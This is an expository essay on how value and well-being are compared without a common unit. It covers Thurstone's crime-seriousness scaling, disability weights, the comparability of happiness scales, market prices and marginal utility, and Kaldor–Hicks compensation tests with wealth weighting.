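Researchers can ask many people to make the same comparison and see whether their answers match, even though nobody can test Ann's pleasure directly against Bob's. Psychologists have asked people to compare crimes, and epidemiologists have asked them to compare illnesses. Economists more often ask people to rate their own lives. The answers show how far judges agree, and agreement is one sense of "objective". Some researchers have also used the answers to assign amounts to things that have no unit.

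### The seriousness of crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone reported an experiment in which 266 students at the University of Chicago compared 19 offences, including vagrancy, forgery and homicide, in all 171 possible pairs. In each pair the students underlined the offence they thought more serious, guessing if the two seemed equal.

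Thurstone wanted to measure how far apart the crimes were as well as rank them, and he used the students' disagreements to do it. If 90 per cent of students called crime A worse than crime B, but only 55 per cent called B worse than C, he thought it was common sense that A and B were further apart than B and C.

He needed a model to say how much further. He assumed that how serious a crime seems to a person varies around an average each time she thinks about it, following the bell-shaped normal curve. When she compares two crimes, the difference between her impressions also follows a normal curve, centred on the distance between the two averages. The milder crime will sometimes seem worse, but less often the further apart the averages are. A share can therefore be converted into a distance using a table of the normal curve. If the unit is the standard deviation of the differences, a share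 of 50 per cent means a distance of 0, 55 per cent means about 0.13, and 90 per cent means about 1.28. The step from B to A is about ten times the step from C to B. The Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers use, converts shares in much the same way with a slightly different curve.

Thurstone set vagrancy at zero because the students judged it least serious, but that zero was arbitrary, so at best he had an interval scale. To keep the calculation manageable, he assumed that differences in perceived seriousness varied equally for every pair of crimes. He also treated the 266 students as one person answering 266 times, an assumption he called a weak point. Suppose 60 per cent call one crime worse than another. Every student may be wavering, or 60 per cent may be certain of one answer and 40 per cent equally certain of the other. The method gives a distance of about 0.25 in both cases, although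 in the second nobody thinks the crimes are close.

The model fitted the answers fairly well. From the scale, Thurstone predicted that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did. Other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. When the students compared the two offences at the top of the scale, 56 per cent called homicide worse than rape, but rape came out higher once Thurstone had used the comparisons with all the other offences. He thought unreliable data might explain the difference, and 56 per cent of 266 people is only about two standard errors from an even split.

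Complete agreement is a bigger problem for the method, because the normal curve turns a share of 100 per cent into an infinite distance. Trynes (1993) asked 78 New Zealand students and army personnel to compare ten crimes, ranging from murder to the possession and use of cannabis. So many of the shares were 0 or 100 per cent that the ordinary calculation failed, and Trynes had to use a version designed for incomplete data. People can also agree almost completely when the difference is tiny. Nearly everyone would say that stealing 101 dollars is worse than stealing 100, yet the two thefts are almost equally bad. Thurstone's distances measure how easily people can tell crimes apart by seriousness. The distances also measure how much worse one crime is than another if his assumptions hold.

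Thurstone wrote that his students' judgements might be "quite wrong" by an objective standard. The students rated all four sex offences on the list above every property offence, which shows how students in Chicago in the 1920s saw these offences. The list also included bootlegging, then a crime under Prohibition, and abortion. Students who had grown up with those laws may have judged an offence serious partly because the state punished it.

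### Which of two people is healthier

The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to diseases and injuries, has put similar questions to far more people. It gives each condition a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for death. A year lived with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as losing a fifth of a healthy year. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, ten health experts set the first large collection of weights in the 1990s by evaluating 483 health states. Critics objected to relying on such a small group, and the later weights draw on answers from more than 60,000 members of the public.

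*The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* describes the surveys of adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania, the United States, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and an internet survey open to anyone. Respondents read about two imaginary people in different states of health and said which was healthier. The short descriptions used everyday language and did not name a disease. The researchers then converted the share of respondents who chose each answer into distances between the states of health, much as Thurstone had.

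Joshua Salomon and colleagues published the first results from the general public in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), before the surveys in the four European countries. They compared each survey's results with the pooled results of all the surveys. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match, was at least 0.9 for every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75.

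This is striking agreement between people who live very differently, but the figures slightly overstate it because the pooled results include the survey being compared with them. A correlation also ignores the size of the unit. If people in one country thought every difference in health was twice as large as people elsewhere did, the correlation could still be perfect, much as doubling Bob's numbers left his choices unchanged. The lower figure for Bangladesh could reflect a different view of illness or trouble with the questions, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

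The comparisons also couldn't show how close any condition was to death. To place the weights between 0 and 1, Salomon and colleagues asked internet respondents which of two health programmes did more for the health of the population. One saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, and the other saved a larger number from an illness that lasts for life but isn't fatal. The conditions' position relative to death therefore rests on a narrower group of respondents and a harder question than their order, which rests on answers from every country surveyed.

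Other researchers have asked different questions. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* lists methods in which people trade years of life for better health, or accept a risk of death for an improvement. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, describe sets of weights based on different panels, descriptions and valuation methods. People who agree on who is healthier may still disagree on how many years of life a cure is worth, for example because one of them hates risk or badly wants to see her grandchildren grow up.

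A more basic objection to treating the weights as comparisons of well-being is that a healthier person may not be better off. A pianist and a singer who each lose a finger may be equally healthy, but the loss could end the pianist's career and merely annoy the singer. In the 2012 results, infertility in people who already had a child received a weight below 0.01. That may be reasonable as a judgement about health, but a couple who long for a second child may think it the worst thing that has happened to them. *Reflections on key methodological decisions* nevertheless describes a weight as reflecting the impact of a disease or injury "on a person's life", which is broader than what respondents were asked to judge.

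The respondents probably agreed partly because the question was narrow. A farmer in Tanzania and a teacher in Peru may both think that someone who can't walk is less healthy than someone with a mild cough, whatever they think makes a good life. If researchers had asked whose life was going better, the respondents would have had to guess what else was in each life, and might have disagreed about how much it mattered.

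### Seven out of ten

In surveys of life satisfaction, people rate their whole lives, typically by answering a question such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Because each person rates a different life, Ann can answer 8 and Bob 6 without disagreeing, so these surveys can't test agreement as Thurstone's study could.

Researchers who compare such answers usually take the numbers at face value. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, this requires each person's scale to be linear, so that the step from 2 to 3 represents the same change in feeling as the step from 7 to 8. The numbers must also mean the same thing for different people and at different times.

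*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows how much can go wrong when we don't know that these conditions hold. Suppose two groups choose among three answers, as Americans do in a long-running survey. The shares in this table are invented.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Mean if scored 0, 1, 2 | Mean if scored 0, 1.5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.40 |
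| Group B | 10% | 65% | 25% | 1.15 | 1.48 |

Group A has the higher mean if the two steps between answers are equal. Group B has the higher mean if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than one and a half times the next step. As with the bags of minerals, we can't tell from the order of the answers alone which numbers to use.

Bond and Lang went further by pointing out that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. The "very happy" people in one group might be ecstatic, and those in the other only just past the threshold. Without assumptions about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer, we can be sure that one group has the higher mean only if nobody in it gives the bottom answer, nobody in the other group gives the top answer, and the share of the happier group giving the top answer is at least as large as the share of the other group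 giving the middle one. Real groups almost never meet these conditions.

Economists therefore usually assume that happiness follows a normal curve within each group. Suppose it does, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in one group, and a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the other. Now stretch the scale by replacing every level of happiness h with eʰ. This keeps everyone in the same order, but it widens the gaps at the top, where the more varied group has more people. The mean of a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes

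exp(μ + σ²/2),

which is about 4.48 for the first group and 5.05 for the second. The ranking has reversed. A stretch or squeeze of this kind can reverse the ranking of any two groups unless their standard deviations are exactly equal.

In a 2018 empirical appendix, Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, disability and the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, and reversed all of them. One was the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that growing national income did not seem to make people happier. If happiness was normally distributed, average happiness in American data from 1973 to 2006 fell slightly as income per person rose. But happiness also became less varied. When Bond and Lang widened the gaps between unhappy people enough, average happiness rose with income instead.

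The simplest reply is to compare medians, which Stevens allowed even on ordinal scales. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that much earlier research had in effect estimated medians but called them means. Reading the results as medians undoes the reversals, at least if everyone reports happiness in the same way. But a median can miss changes that matter for policy, because it doesn't move if the unhappiest tenth of a country becomes much more miserable.

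### How uneven the steps are

A reversal matters less if it requires people to use the scale in an absurd way. Larroulet Philippi (2023), in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, worked out how uneven the steps between answers would have to be to reverse some published comparisons. Easterlin had compared the happiness of Americans in different income groups on a three-point scale. The richest group remains happier on average than the second richest unless the first step is at least eight times as large as the second. Denmark remains ahead of the United Kingdom in life satisfaction unless the first three steps on the scale are 86 times larger than the last seven. These calculations assume that everyone who gives the same answer has the same level of well-being, so they don't address Bond and Lang's objection about differences among those people.

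In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people how they space the answers on a life satisfaction scale. In April 2026 they surveyed 578 people in the United States and 549 in the United Kingdom, aiming for samples that represented each country's adults. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then saw a slider for each answer, placed at random along a line with fixed ends. They moved the sliders until the distances between them matched what they had meant by the numbers.

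Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven the gaps between neighbouring answers were by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value. The result, C, is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. If the first gap is the larger one, the ranking of the two groups in the table reverses once C passes 0.2. Among respondents who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17. About 36 per cent said they had intended exactly equal gaps, and very few had a C above 0.5.

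People may not know how they use a scale, so it is useful to check with a method that relies less on introspection. Kaiser and Lepinteur also had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then report it in ordinary units. The average height of the people who chose each rating shows how far apart the ratings are in actual height, and these averages gave a C of about 0.14. The same test with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. This check assumes that people use numbers for satisfaction roughly as they do for height, though they can see and compare heights.

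Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. If any increasing change of scale is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign. If C is no higher than about 0.2, about 25 per cent can. Within that limit, hardly any of the estimates that were significant at the 5 per cent level and on which a paper's conclusions depended could change sign. The sizes of effects, which are needed to weigh one effect on well-being against another, were much less secure. Unemployment nearly always goes with lower satisfaction and higher income with higher satisfaction, but the income needed to make up for losing a job varies a great deal with the spacing.

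### From answers to actions

Equal spacing would be of little use if the answers were noise. To test whether they were, Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia over periods of 20 to 34 years. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their housing, partner, job or health. Kaiser and Oswald then checked whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year.

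People who gave lower ratings were more likely to do these things. In nine of the twelve comparisons, a single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education and marital status. The advantage was often slight. For moving house in Germany, a model with the rating accounted for 9.1 per cent of the variation and a model with the other facts for 8.9 per cent. For changing jobs in the United Kingdom, the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent. The rating did worst on hospital visits, where the other facts predicted better in two of the three countries, perhaps because a doctor or relative made the decision.

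The relationship was also nearly linear, with each extra point of satisfaction lowering the chance of leaving by a similar amount, especially in the part of the scale where most answers fell. Kaiser and Oswald concluded that people behave as though they could sense a reliable numerical scale within themselves. Kaiser and Oswald couldn't explain how people do this.

A straight line doesn't prove that the scale is equally spaced, because the researchers could observe reports and actions but not the feelings in between. If people compress their feelings at one end of the scale when they report them, and their tendency to act on those feelings curves the opposite way, the two curves could cancel out and produce a straight line. Larroulet Philippi describes the same problem in experiments on loudness, where the relation between a sound and a listener's report doesn't show whether the curve comes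 from how people hear or how they report what they hear.

The study also followed the same people over time and compared each person's ratings with their own average. This is good evidence that a fall from 7 to 5 reflects a real change for Ann, but it doesn't show that Ann's 7 means the same as Bob's.

### Whether one person's 7 is another's

Bond and Lang noted that a survey with three possible answers can't distinguish men who are happier than women from men who have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With four answers and some assumptions about how happiness is distributed, they could test the hypothesis that different groups reported in the same way, and they rejected it in every test.

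In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested whether people use rating scales differently by asking calibration questions, designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people look at the same circle and one rates its size 4 out of 10 while the other rates it 7, then unless their eyesight differs, the gap comes from how they use numbers. A researcher can allow for that gap when comparing their happiness. Among about 3,350 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use that were related to demographic characteristics. These workers are not a random sample of any country, and people may use numbers differently when rating their own lives than when rating circles.

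Some people use only a few round answers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicted who did this, and that the effect was large. This helps explain why education had long seemed to add little to life satisfaction, or even to reduce it, once researchers allowed for income, because part of education's apparent effect came from how people answered. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that personal characteristics explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in how unevenly people spaced the steps on the scale. The two results are compatible, because a person may think of the steps as equal and still skip most of them.

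Even people who use the numbers the same way may be judging different things. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. *Between Thickness and Comparability*, a paper for a 2026 conference, argues that the answers are easy to compare across countries because the question leaves open what makes a life good. One woman may answer 7 because her children are well and another because she has paid off her debts, so their matching answers don't show that they agree about value.

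### When judges share a mistake

If competent judges in many countries agree that one condition is less healthy than another, the comparison is objective in the sense that judges agree on it. Their agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the comparison is true independently of anyone's attitude. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, most people consistently judge a line with outward-splaying tails to be longer than a line of the same length with arrowheads, and a ruler shows that they are wrong. If a similar illusion affected judgements about lives, we would have no physical measurement to reveal the error.

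Agreement is stronger evidence when the judges reach their views independently. Suppose each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if they all learned the answer from the same teacher, the majority is no more reliable than the teacher. Thurstone's students shared a university, a country and a period, so their agreement is weak evidence about how bad the offences were. The health surveys are less vulnerable to this problem, because a bias peculiar to Peru is unlikely to appear in Tanzania as well.

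Some biases may be common to nearly everyone who is healthy. People who have never had a serious injury may imagine the terrible first weeks and forget that those who live with one often adjust. Researchers can look for such a bias by asking people who have the condition. In *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) built weights from the reports of 29,770 injured people as an alternative to the judgements of panels. If patients and the public disagree, at least one group is probably mistaken, but we can't assume it is the public. Patients know what the condition is like, but they may have lowered their expectations or forgotten what they could do before.

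A rating can also predict behaviour without being correct. A person may leave a good job because she wrongly thinks it is bad, and her low rating will still have predicted her departure. The grass counter would presumably rate his life 10 out of 10 and never look for another occupation, so his rating would predict his behaviour very well even though Moore would think he was wasting his life.

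## What a market price measures

Economists have often trusted purchases more than survey answers because a buyer gives up money that could have bought something else, while someone who rates her life 9 out of 10 gives up nothing by choosing a high number. Purchases also produce figures in a single unit. If a violin sells for 2,000 dollars and a bicycle for 200, anyone can check that one price is ten times the other, but it is harder to say what the violin has ten times as much of.

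### One more bicycle

Suppose five people in a town want a second-hand bicycle, and five others own one they might sell. The buyers would pay at most 90, 80, 70, 50 and 40 dollars. The owners would accept no less than 20, 30, 45, 65 and 85. At a price of 40, all five buyers want a bicycle but only two owners will sell, so disappointed buyers offer more. At 80, four owners want to sell but only two buyers will pay. At 60, three buyers will pay and three owners will sell, so nobody has a reason to offer a different price.

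The price of 60 dollars shows only that the next potential buyer would pay less than that and the next potential seller would want more. None of these ten people thinks a bicycle is worth exactly 60 dollars. In a large market, bids and offers lie close together, so both of these amounts are close to the price. The price is then the rate at which buyers and sellers will exchange money for one more bicycle. Nobody can tell from the price that the keenest buyer would have paid 90 dollars.

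People who buy goods in quantity also adjust how much they buy, and Hicks (1939) described the result in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. If a loaf costs two dollars and a litre of milk costs one, a shopper who would give up three litres of milk for another loaf should buy more bread and less milk until she would give up only two litres for another loaf. Every other shopper who buys both does the same, and competing producers expand until the cost of making one more loaf or litre equals its price. Everyone would then exchange bread for milk at the same rate. This resembles the agreement among judges in the health surveys, but shoppers reach it by buying different amounts, so one family may buy far more bread than another.

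Prices also change for reasons unrelated to how good a thing is. If the two keenest buyers lose their jobs and can now afford only 35 dollars each, the price of a bicycle falls to between 40 and 45 dollars, although they need bicycles as much as before. It would also fall if more owners decided to sell, or if buyers wrongly believed that the brakes were faulty. Hicks added that people affect one another in many ways that nobody pays for. For example, the price of coal may cover the miner's wages but not the harm to a neighbour who coughs from the smoke.

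### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith distinguished "value in use" from "value in exchange" in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the chapter *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, reproduced by AdamSmithWorks, he observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal.

Economists now explain this with the theory of marginal utility, the utility of one additional unit. Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger developed the theory independently. Econlib's *William Stanley Jevons* gives the example of a thirsty person who gets a great deal of utility from a first glass of water, less from the second and third, and eventually refuses any more.

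Suppose a woman would pay up to 500 dollars for her first bucket of water on a hot day, 50 for the second, 5 for the third, 1 for the fourth and 10 cents for the fifth. At 10 cents a bucket, she buys five. She pays 50 cents in total but would have paid up to 556.10 dollars rather than go without water. She would also pay up to 310 dollars for a diamond that costs 300. One more bucket is worth far less to her than the diamond, but all five buckets together are worth more. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what she actually pays. Hers is 555.60 dollars on the water and 10 dollars on the diamond.

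Multiplying prices by quantities is therefore a poor measure of what people would lose if a good disappeared. By that calculation, the water is worth 50 cents and the diamond 300 dollars. Hicks criticised Pigou on this point. Pigou wanted to maximise the sum of consumers' surpluses, but because that was awkward to handle, he used the real value of national income, which Hicks called "not the same thing at all".

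Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk explained marginal value with a farmer who has five sacks of grain. The farmer needs the first to survive and the second to be strong enough to work. He feeds his animals with the third, makes spirits from the fourth, and uses the fifth to feed birds he keeps for amusement. If a thief takes any one sack, the farmer stops feeding the birds. A single sack is therefore worth only the pleasure he gets from the birds, while all five together are worth his life to him. He can work this out without a unit of value, because he only has to know which use he would give up first.

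### What an exchange shows

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Human Action* (in the chapter excerpted in Mises Daily as *Valuation Without Calculation*) that people exchange goods because they value them unequally. Many writers from Aristotle to Marx had assumed that goods exchange because they are equal in value. But if a man values a shirt as much as two pounds of butter, he has no reason to swap one for the other. He trades because he prefers the shirt, and the other person trades because she prefers the butter. Mises wrote elsewhere that a judgement of value "does not measure, it grades". Their trade shows that they rank the two goods in opposite orders, without either of them having measured anything.

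Mises accepted that desires differ in intensity, but thought that people could only feel this intensity, not express it to others. He also thought that no one could construct a unit of value, because a person values the second pound of butter less than the first. He regarded prices as historical events. A shirt might trade for two pounds of butter on a particular day, in particular circumstances, and may never trade at that rate again.

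The American journalist Henry Hazlitt made a similar argument, which appears in FEE's *Can Value Be Measured?* (2016). If a man refuses 475 dollars for a painting and accepts 500, we know he valued it somewhere between the two, but not exactly where. Hazlitt added that money is a poor measuring rod. A foot is always the same length, but the value of a dollar changes, so when the price of a painting rises we can't be sure whether the painting has become more valuable or the dollar less. He thought people could choose without measuring value. Someone deciding between a book, the theatre and a game of bridge may know which she prefers without knowing by how much.

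The painting is weaker evidence than Hazlitt supposed. A dealer who offered 480, 485 and 490 in turn could have found the owner's limit more precisely, much as using more copies of a rod gives another decimal place of its length. So we can often measure how much money a thing is worth to someone at a given time, but we can't treat that figure as an amount of satisfaction, because a dollar may mean more to the same person when he is poor than when he is rich.

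Mises also went too far when he said there was no way to construct a unit of value. Each additional pound of butter is worth less than the last, but conjoint measurement and the standard gamble can construct a unit without assuming that equal pounds have equal value. Both methods require a series of carefully designed choices, however, and a sale is only one choice by each party. Mises was therefore right that a price by itself records an exchange and not an amount of value.

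A purchase may not show what satisfies the buyer. Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), noted that people sometimes desire things for satisfactions they hope to get but don't. He therefore objected to economists who used "utility" for both desire and satisfaction. If a man pays 60 dollars for a bicycle and never rides it, the price suggests how much he wanted it when he bought it, but not how much satisfaction it gave him.

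### Why people rely on prices anyway

Jevons saw no way to compare feelings between minds, but in *The Theory of Political Economy* (Online Library of Liberty edition) he says that economics might gradually become an exact science if we had complete statistics of the quantities people consume and the prices they pay. Anyone could check such figures, and collecting them would not require looking into anyone's mind.

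Prices also discourage exaggeration. When Ann and Bob argued about the spare room, Bob could have claimed, without giving anything up, that the workshop mattered a thousand times more to him than music did to Ann. Suppose they bargain instead. Ann would pay up to 80 dollars a month to have a practice room rather than a workshop, and Bob would give up the workshop for anything above 50. If she pays him 65, both prefer the result to a workshop with no payment, and they reach it without comparing their satisfactions.

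Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes probably the strongest argument for prices. It asks how people can fit their plans together when each knows only a little, mostly about their own circumstances. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone discovers a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers who have heard of neither event begin to use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the people who already used those substitutes economise too. No planner could collect all the relevant facts in time, because many of them, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, are true of one place for only a few days.

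Hayek wrote that the figure attached to each resource "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing". Tin doesn't become better when a mine closes, but saving it becomes more important, given everything else people want to do with it. He thought it a great advantage that buyers need not know why the price has risen, but this is a drawback for someone who wants to know how much good the tin does. The price could be the same whether hospitals need more tin or rich collectors have started buying tin soldiers.

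*Prices and values*, from the British free-market think tank IEA, makes the bolder claim that a market price is "in a very real sense" a signal of a thing's value for people at large. But a market adds up people's purchases, and some people can buy much more than others. Ann may have outbid Bob because music meant more to her than bicycles did to him, or because she earned more.

### A higher bid for a smaller gain

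To separate these explanations, suppose that the part of a person's well-being that depends on money equals the natural logarithm of her wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount, about 0.69, whether she starts with 10,000 dollars or 100,000. Suppose also that one unit of well-being is the same for everyone, which we could not learn from any market.

Now consider a medicine that would add 0.05 to the well-being of someone with 10,000 dollars. The most she would pay for it, p, is the sum that would leave her exactly as well off as she was without it:

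ln(10,000 − p) + 0.05 = ln(10,000)

p = 10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.05)) ≈ 488.

Another person has 100,000 dollars, and the medicine would add only 0.01 to his well-being. By the same calculation, he would pay up to 100,000 × (1 − e^(−0.01)), or about 995 dollars. If the seller auctions a single dose, he gets it, although he would gain a fifth as much as she would. For small gains like these, the most a person would bid is roughly the gain multiplied by their wealth, so having ten times as much money more than makes up for his smaller gain.

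Each bid accurately reflects what the bidder would give up, and the auction would be just as misleading about need if everyone were perfectly informed. Anyone who uses bids as data on well-being, whether to evaluate a road project or to train an AI system, has to correct for differences in wealth or accept that rich people's gains will count for more.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Governments often choose between projects that have no market price, such as a bypass that saves drivers time but brings noise to a village. In cost-benefit analysis, economists estimate how much those who gain would pay for the project and how much compensation those who lose would need. If the drivers would pay 10 million dollars in total and the villagers would need 6 million, the project has a net benefit of 4 million.

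The usual justification comes from an argument about the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper but harmed landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landowners' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Robbins thought economists had no basis for doing so. Nicholas Kaldor answered in 1939 that they didn't need to. It was enough that the gainers could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor considered it a political question whether they should actually do so. Hicks adopted the same test later that year.

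If the drivers do pay the villagers, say, 8 million dollars, and the payments are shared out suitably, everyone is better off by their own ranking, and nobody has to compare one person's gain with another's. But the bypass still meets the Kaldor–Hicks test if the villagers get nothing. Saying that society is better off in that case requires comparing the drivers' gains with the villagers' losses, by treating a dollar to a driver as equal to a dollar to a villager.

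The medicine example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the poorer person already owns the dose. She would sell it for anything above about 513 dollars, and the richer person would pay up to 995. If he buys it for 700, her well-being rises by about 0.018 and his by 0.003. If someone takes it from her and gives it to him, she loses 0.05 and he gains 0.01, but the transfer still passes the test because he could have compensated her. If he owns the dose, he would want at least 1,005 dollars for it and she can offer only 488, so giving it to her fails. *CBA Generalized* makes the same objection by pointing out that, leaving incentives aside, a theft fails the test only if the thief is too poor to pay what the owner would have accepted.

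Hicks wrote that reforms carried out without compensation had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He didn't think compensation was always due, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a way of paying for the losses, and to count any harm to production from the necessary taxes.

Estimates for Kaldor's example suggest that the test can miss what matters most about a reform. In *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, Irwin and Chepeliev (2020) modelled the British economy of the 1840s and found that repealing the Corn Laws left the country's overall welfare roughly unchanged. VoxEU's article of the same title reports that the richest tenth lost about 1 to 2 per cent of their welfare and everyone else gained about 0.5 per cent. If the total hardly changed, the case for repeal depends mainly on whether the gain to the other nine-tenths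 mattered more than the loss to the richest, a judgement Kaldor hoped economists could avoid.

### Scitovsky's reversal

The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that a move from one situation to another can pass the test, and so can the move back. For example, suppose Ann prefers bread to wine and Bob prefers wine to bread, but each would rather have one of each than two of the same.

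| | Ann has | Bob has | Possible payment | Result of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 loaves | 1 bottle | Ann gives Bob a loaf | Ann has 1 loaf; Bob has 1 loaf and 1 bottle |
| Plan 2 | 1 loaf | 2 bottles | Bob gives Ann a bottle | Ann has 1 loaf and 1 bottle; Bob has 1 bottle |

Suppose they start with Plan 1 and consider Plan 2. Bob would gain and Ann would lose, but Bob could give her a bottle. She would then have one of each, which she likes better than two loaves, and he would be no worse off than under Plan 1. So Plan 2 passes the test. Now suppose they start with Plan 2 and consider Plan 1. Ann could give Bob a loaf, which would leave him better off than under Plan 2 and her no worse off. So Plan 1 passes too, which means that each plan counts as an improvement on the other under this test.

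Scitovsky proposed calling a change an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. This rule removes the contradiction but leaves Ann and Bob's case undecided. Paul Samuelson thought the rule too weak because it still depended on how the goods were divided at the start. He wanted to compare every division possible under one plan with every division possible under the other, and few real changes will pass that stricter test.

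Sums of money can be even less consistent than the test itself. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that, when prices differ between two situations, the total gainers would pay can exceed the total losers would need both for the move there and for the move back. Feldman notes that this cannot happen if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same, and that cost-benefit studies usually assume the second. That assumption is reasonable for a village bypass but much less so for the repeal of the Corn Laws, whose purpose was to make bread cheaper relative to other things.

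### Weights for income

One way to correct for wealth is to multiply each person's dollars by a weight. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, an extra dollar adds about 1/10,000 to the well-being of the woman with 10,000 dollars and about 1/100,000 to that of the man with 100,000, so her dollars should count ten times as much as his. Her bid of 488 dollars then becomes 4,880 against his 995. That ratio of nearly five to one roughly matches the ratio of their gains from the medicine.

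The size of the weights depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, has used a figure of 1.3, whereas the logarithm implies 1. At 1.3, the poorer person's dollars would count about 20 times as much as the richer person's, since 10 to the power of 1.3 is about 20. Economists can estimate such figures from how people save or insure themselves, but those estimates show only how a dollar's value changes within one person's life.

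To apply the weights across people, someone must also judge that a given amount of wealth does roughly the same for everyone. Suppose the richer man feels everything ten times as strongly as we assumed. Money and medicine would both add ten times as much to his well-being, so he would still bid 995 dollars, but he would gain 0.1 from the dose, twice as much as the poorer woman. As with Bob's doubled numbers, we can't tell from his choices which description is right. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts that Pigou relied on this judgement when he argued for taxing the rich to help the poor, and that Robbins objected to it.

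Leaving out the weights is also a judgement. Hicks compared people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles, whose readings nobody can combine without weighting them. Equal weights, he wrote, "are just one possible system". Counting every dollar equally assumes that a dollar matters as much to a rich man as to a poor woman, which is less plausible than that it matters more to her. A government might also favour the poor because it thinks fairness requires it, but the weights would then not be estimates of anything about the people concerned.

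### Paying and accepting

Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to give something up. It usually exceeds her willingness to pay for the same thing. Hicks defined the two ideas precisely. For a change that benefits someone, the compensating variation is the most she would pay to get it, and the equivalent variation is the least she would accept to go without it.

Wealth explains part of the gap, because a person can't pay more than she has but can ask for any sum. The woman with 10,000 dollars would pay up to 488 dollars for the medicine that adds 0.05, and if she already owned it, she wouldn't sell it for less than 513. If the medicine added 1 instead, those prices would be 6,321 and 17,183 dollars.

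This can decide a public question. Suppose a company would make 1 million dollars by damming a river, and each of 100 villagers with 10,000 dollars would lose 1 unit of well-being without the river. Together the villagers would pay at most about 632,000 dollars to keep it, which isn't enough to stop the company if it has a right to build. They would want at least 1.72 million dollars to give the river up, which is more than the company would pay if the right is theirs. The calculation favors the dam in the first case and not in the second, although the river, the villagers and the profits are the same, because the river's value in money depends on who holds the right to it.

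The gap also appears where wealth can hardly matter. In experiments reported in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of the participants and let them sell to the others. Owners typically asked about twice as much as the others would pay. They concluded that people dislike losing a mug more than they like gaining one. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler disputed this in 2005. When they trained participants in the procedure, let them practise and kept their decisions anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared. Some of the gap may therefore come from bargaining habits, such as asking for more than one expects to get. Under either explanation, a single asking price may not reflect a settled value that the owner places on the mug.

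### Things people judge as citizens

Mark Sagoff objected to cost-benefit analysis for a different reason. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. When he asked his students about it, few wanted to backpack in the wilderness and many would have enjoyed the resort, but nearly all said the government should not allow it. Sagoff argued that they had said what they wanted for themselves as consumers, but had judged what the country should do as citizens. He thought it was a mistake to treat that judgement as another want and ask how much they would pay to satisfy it.

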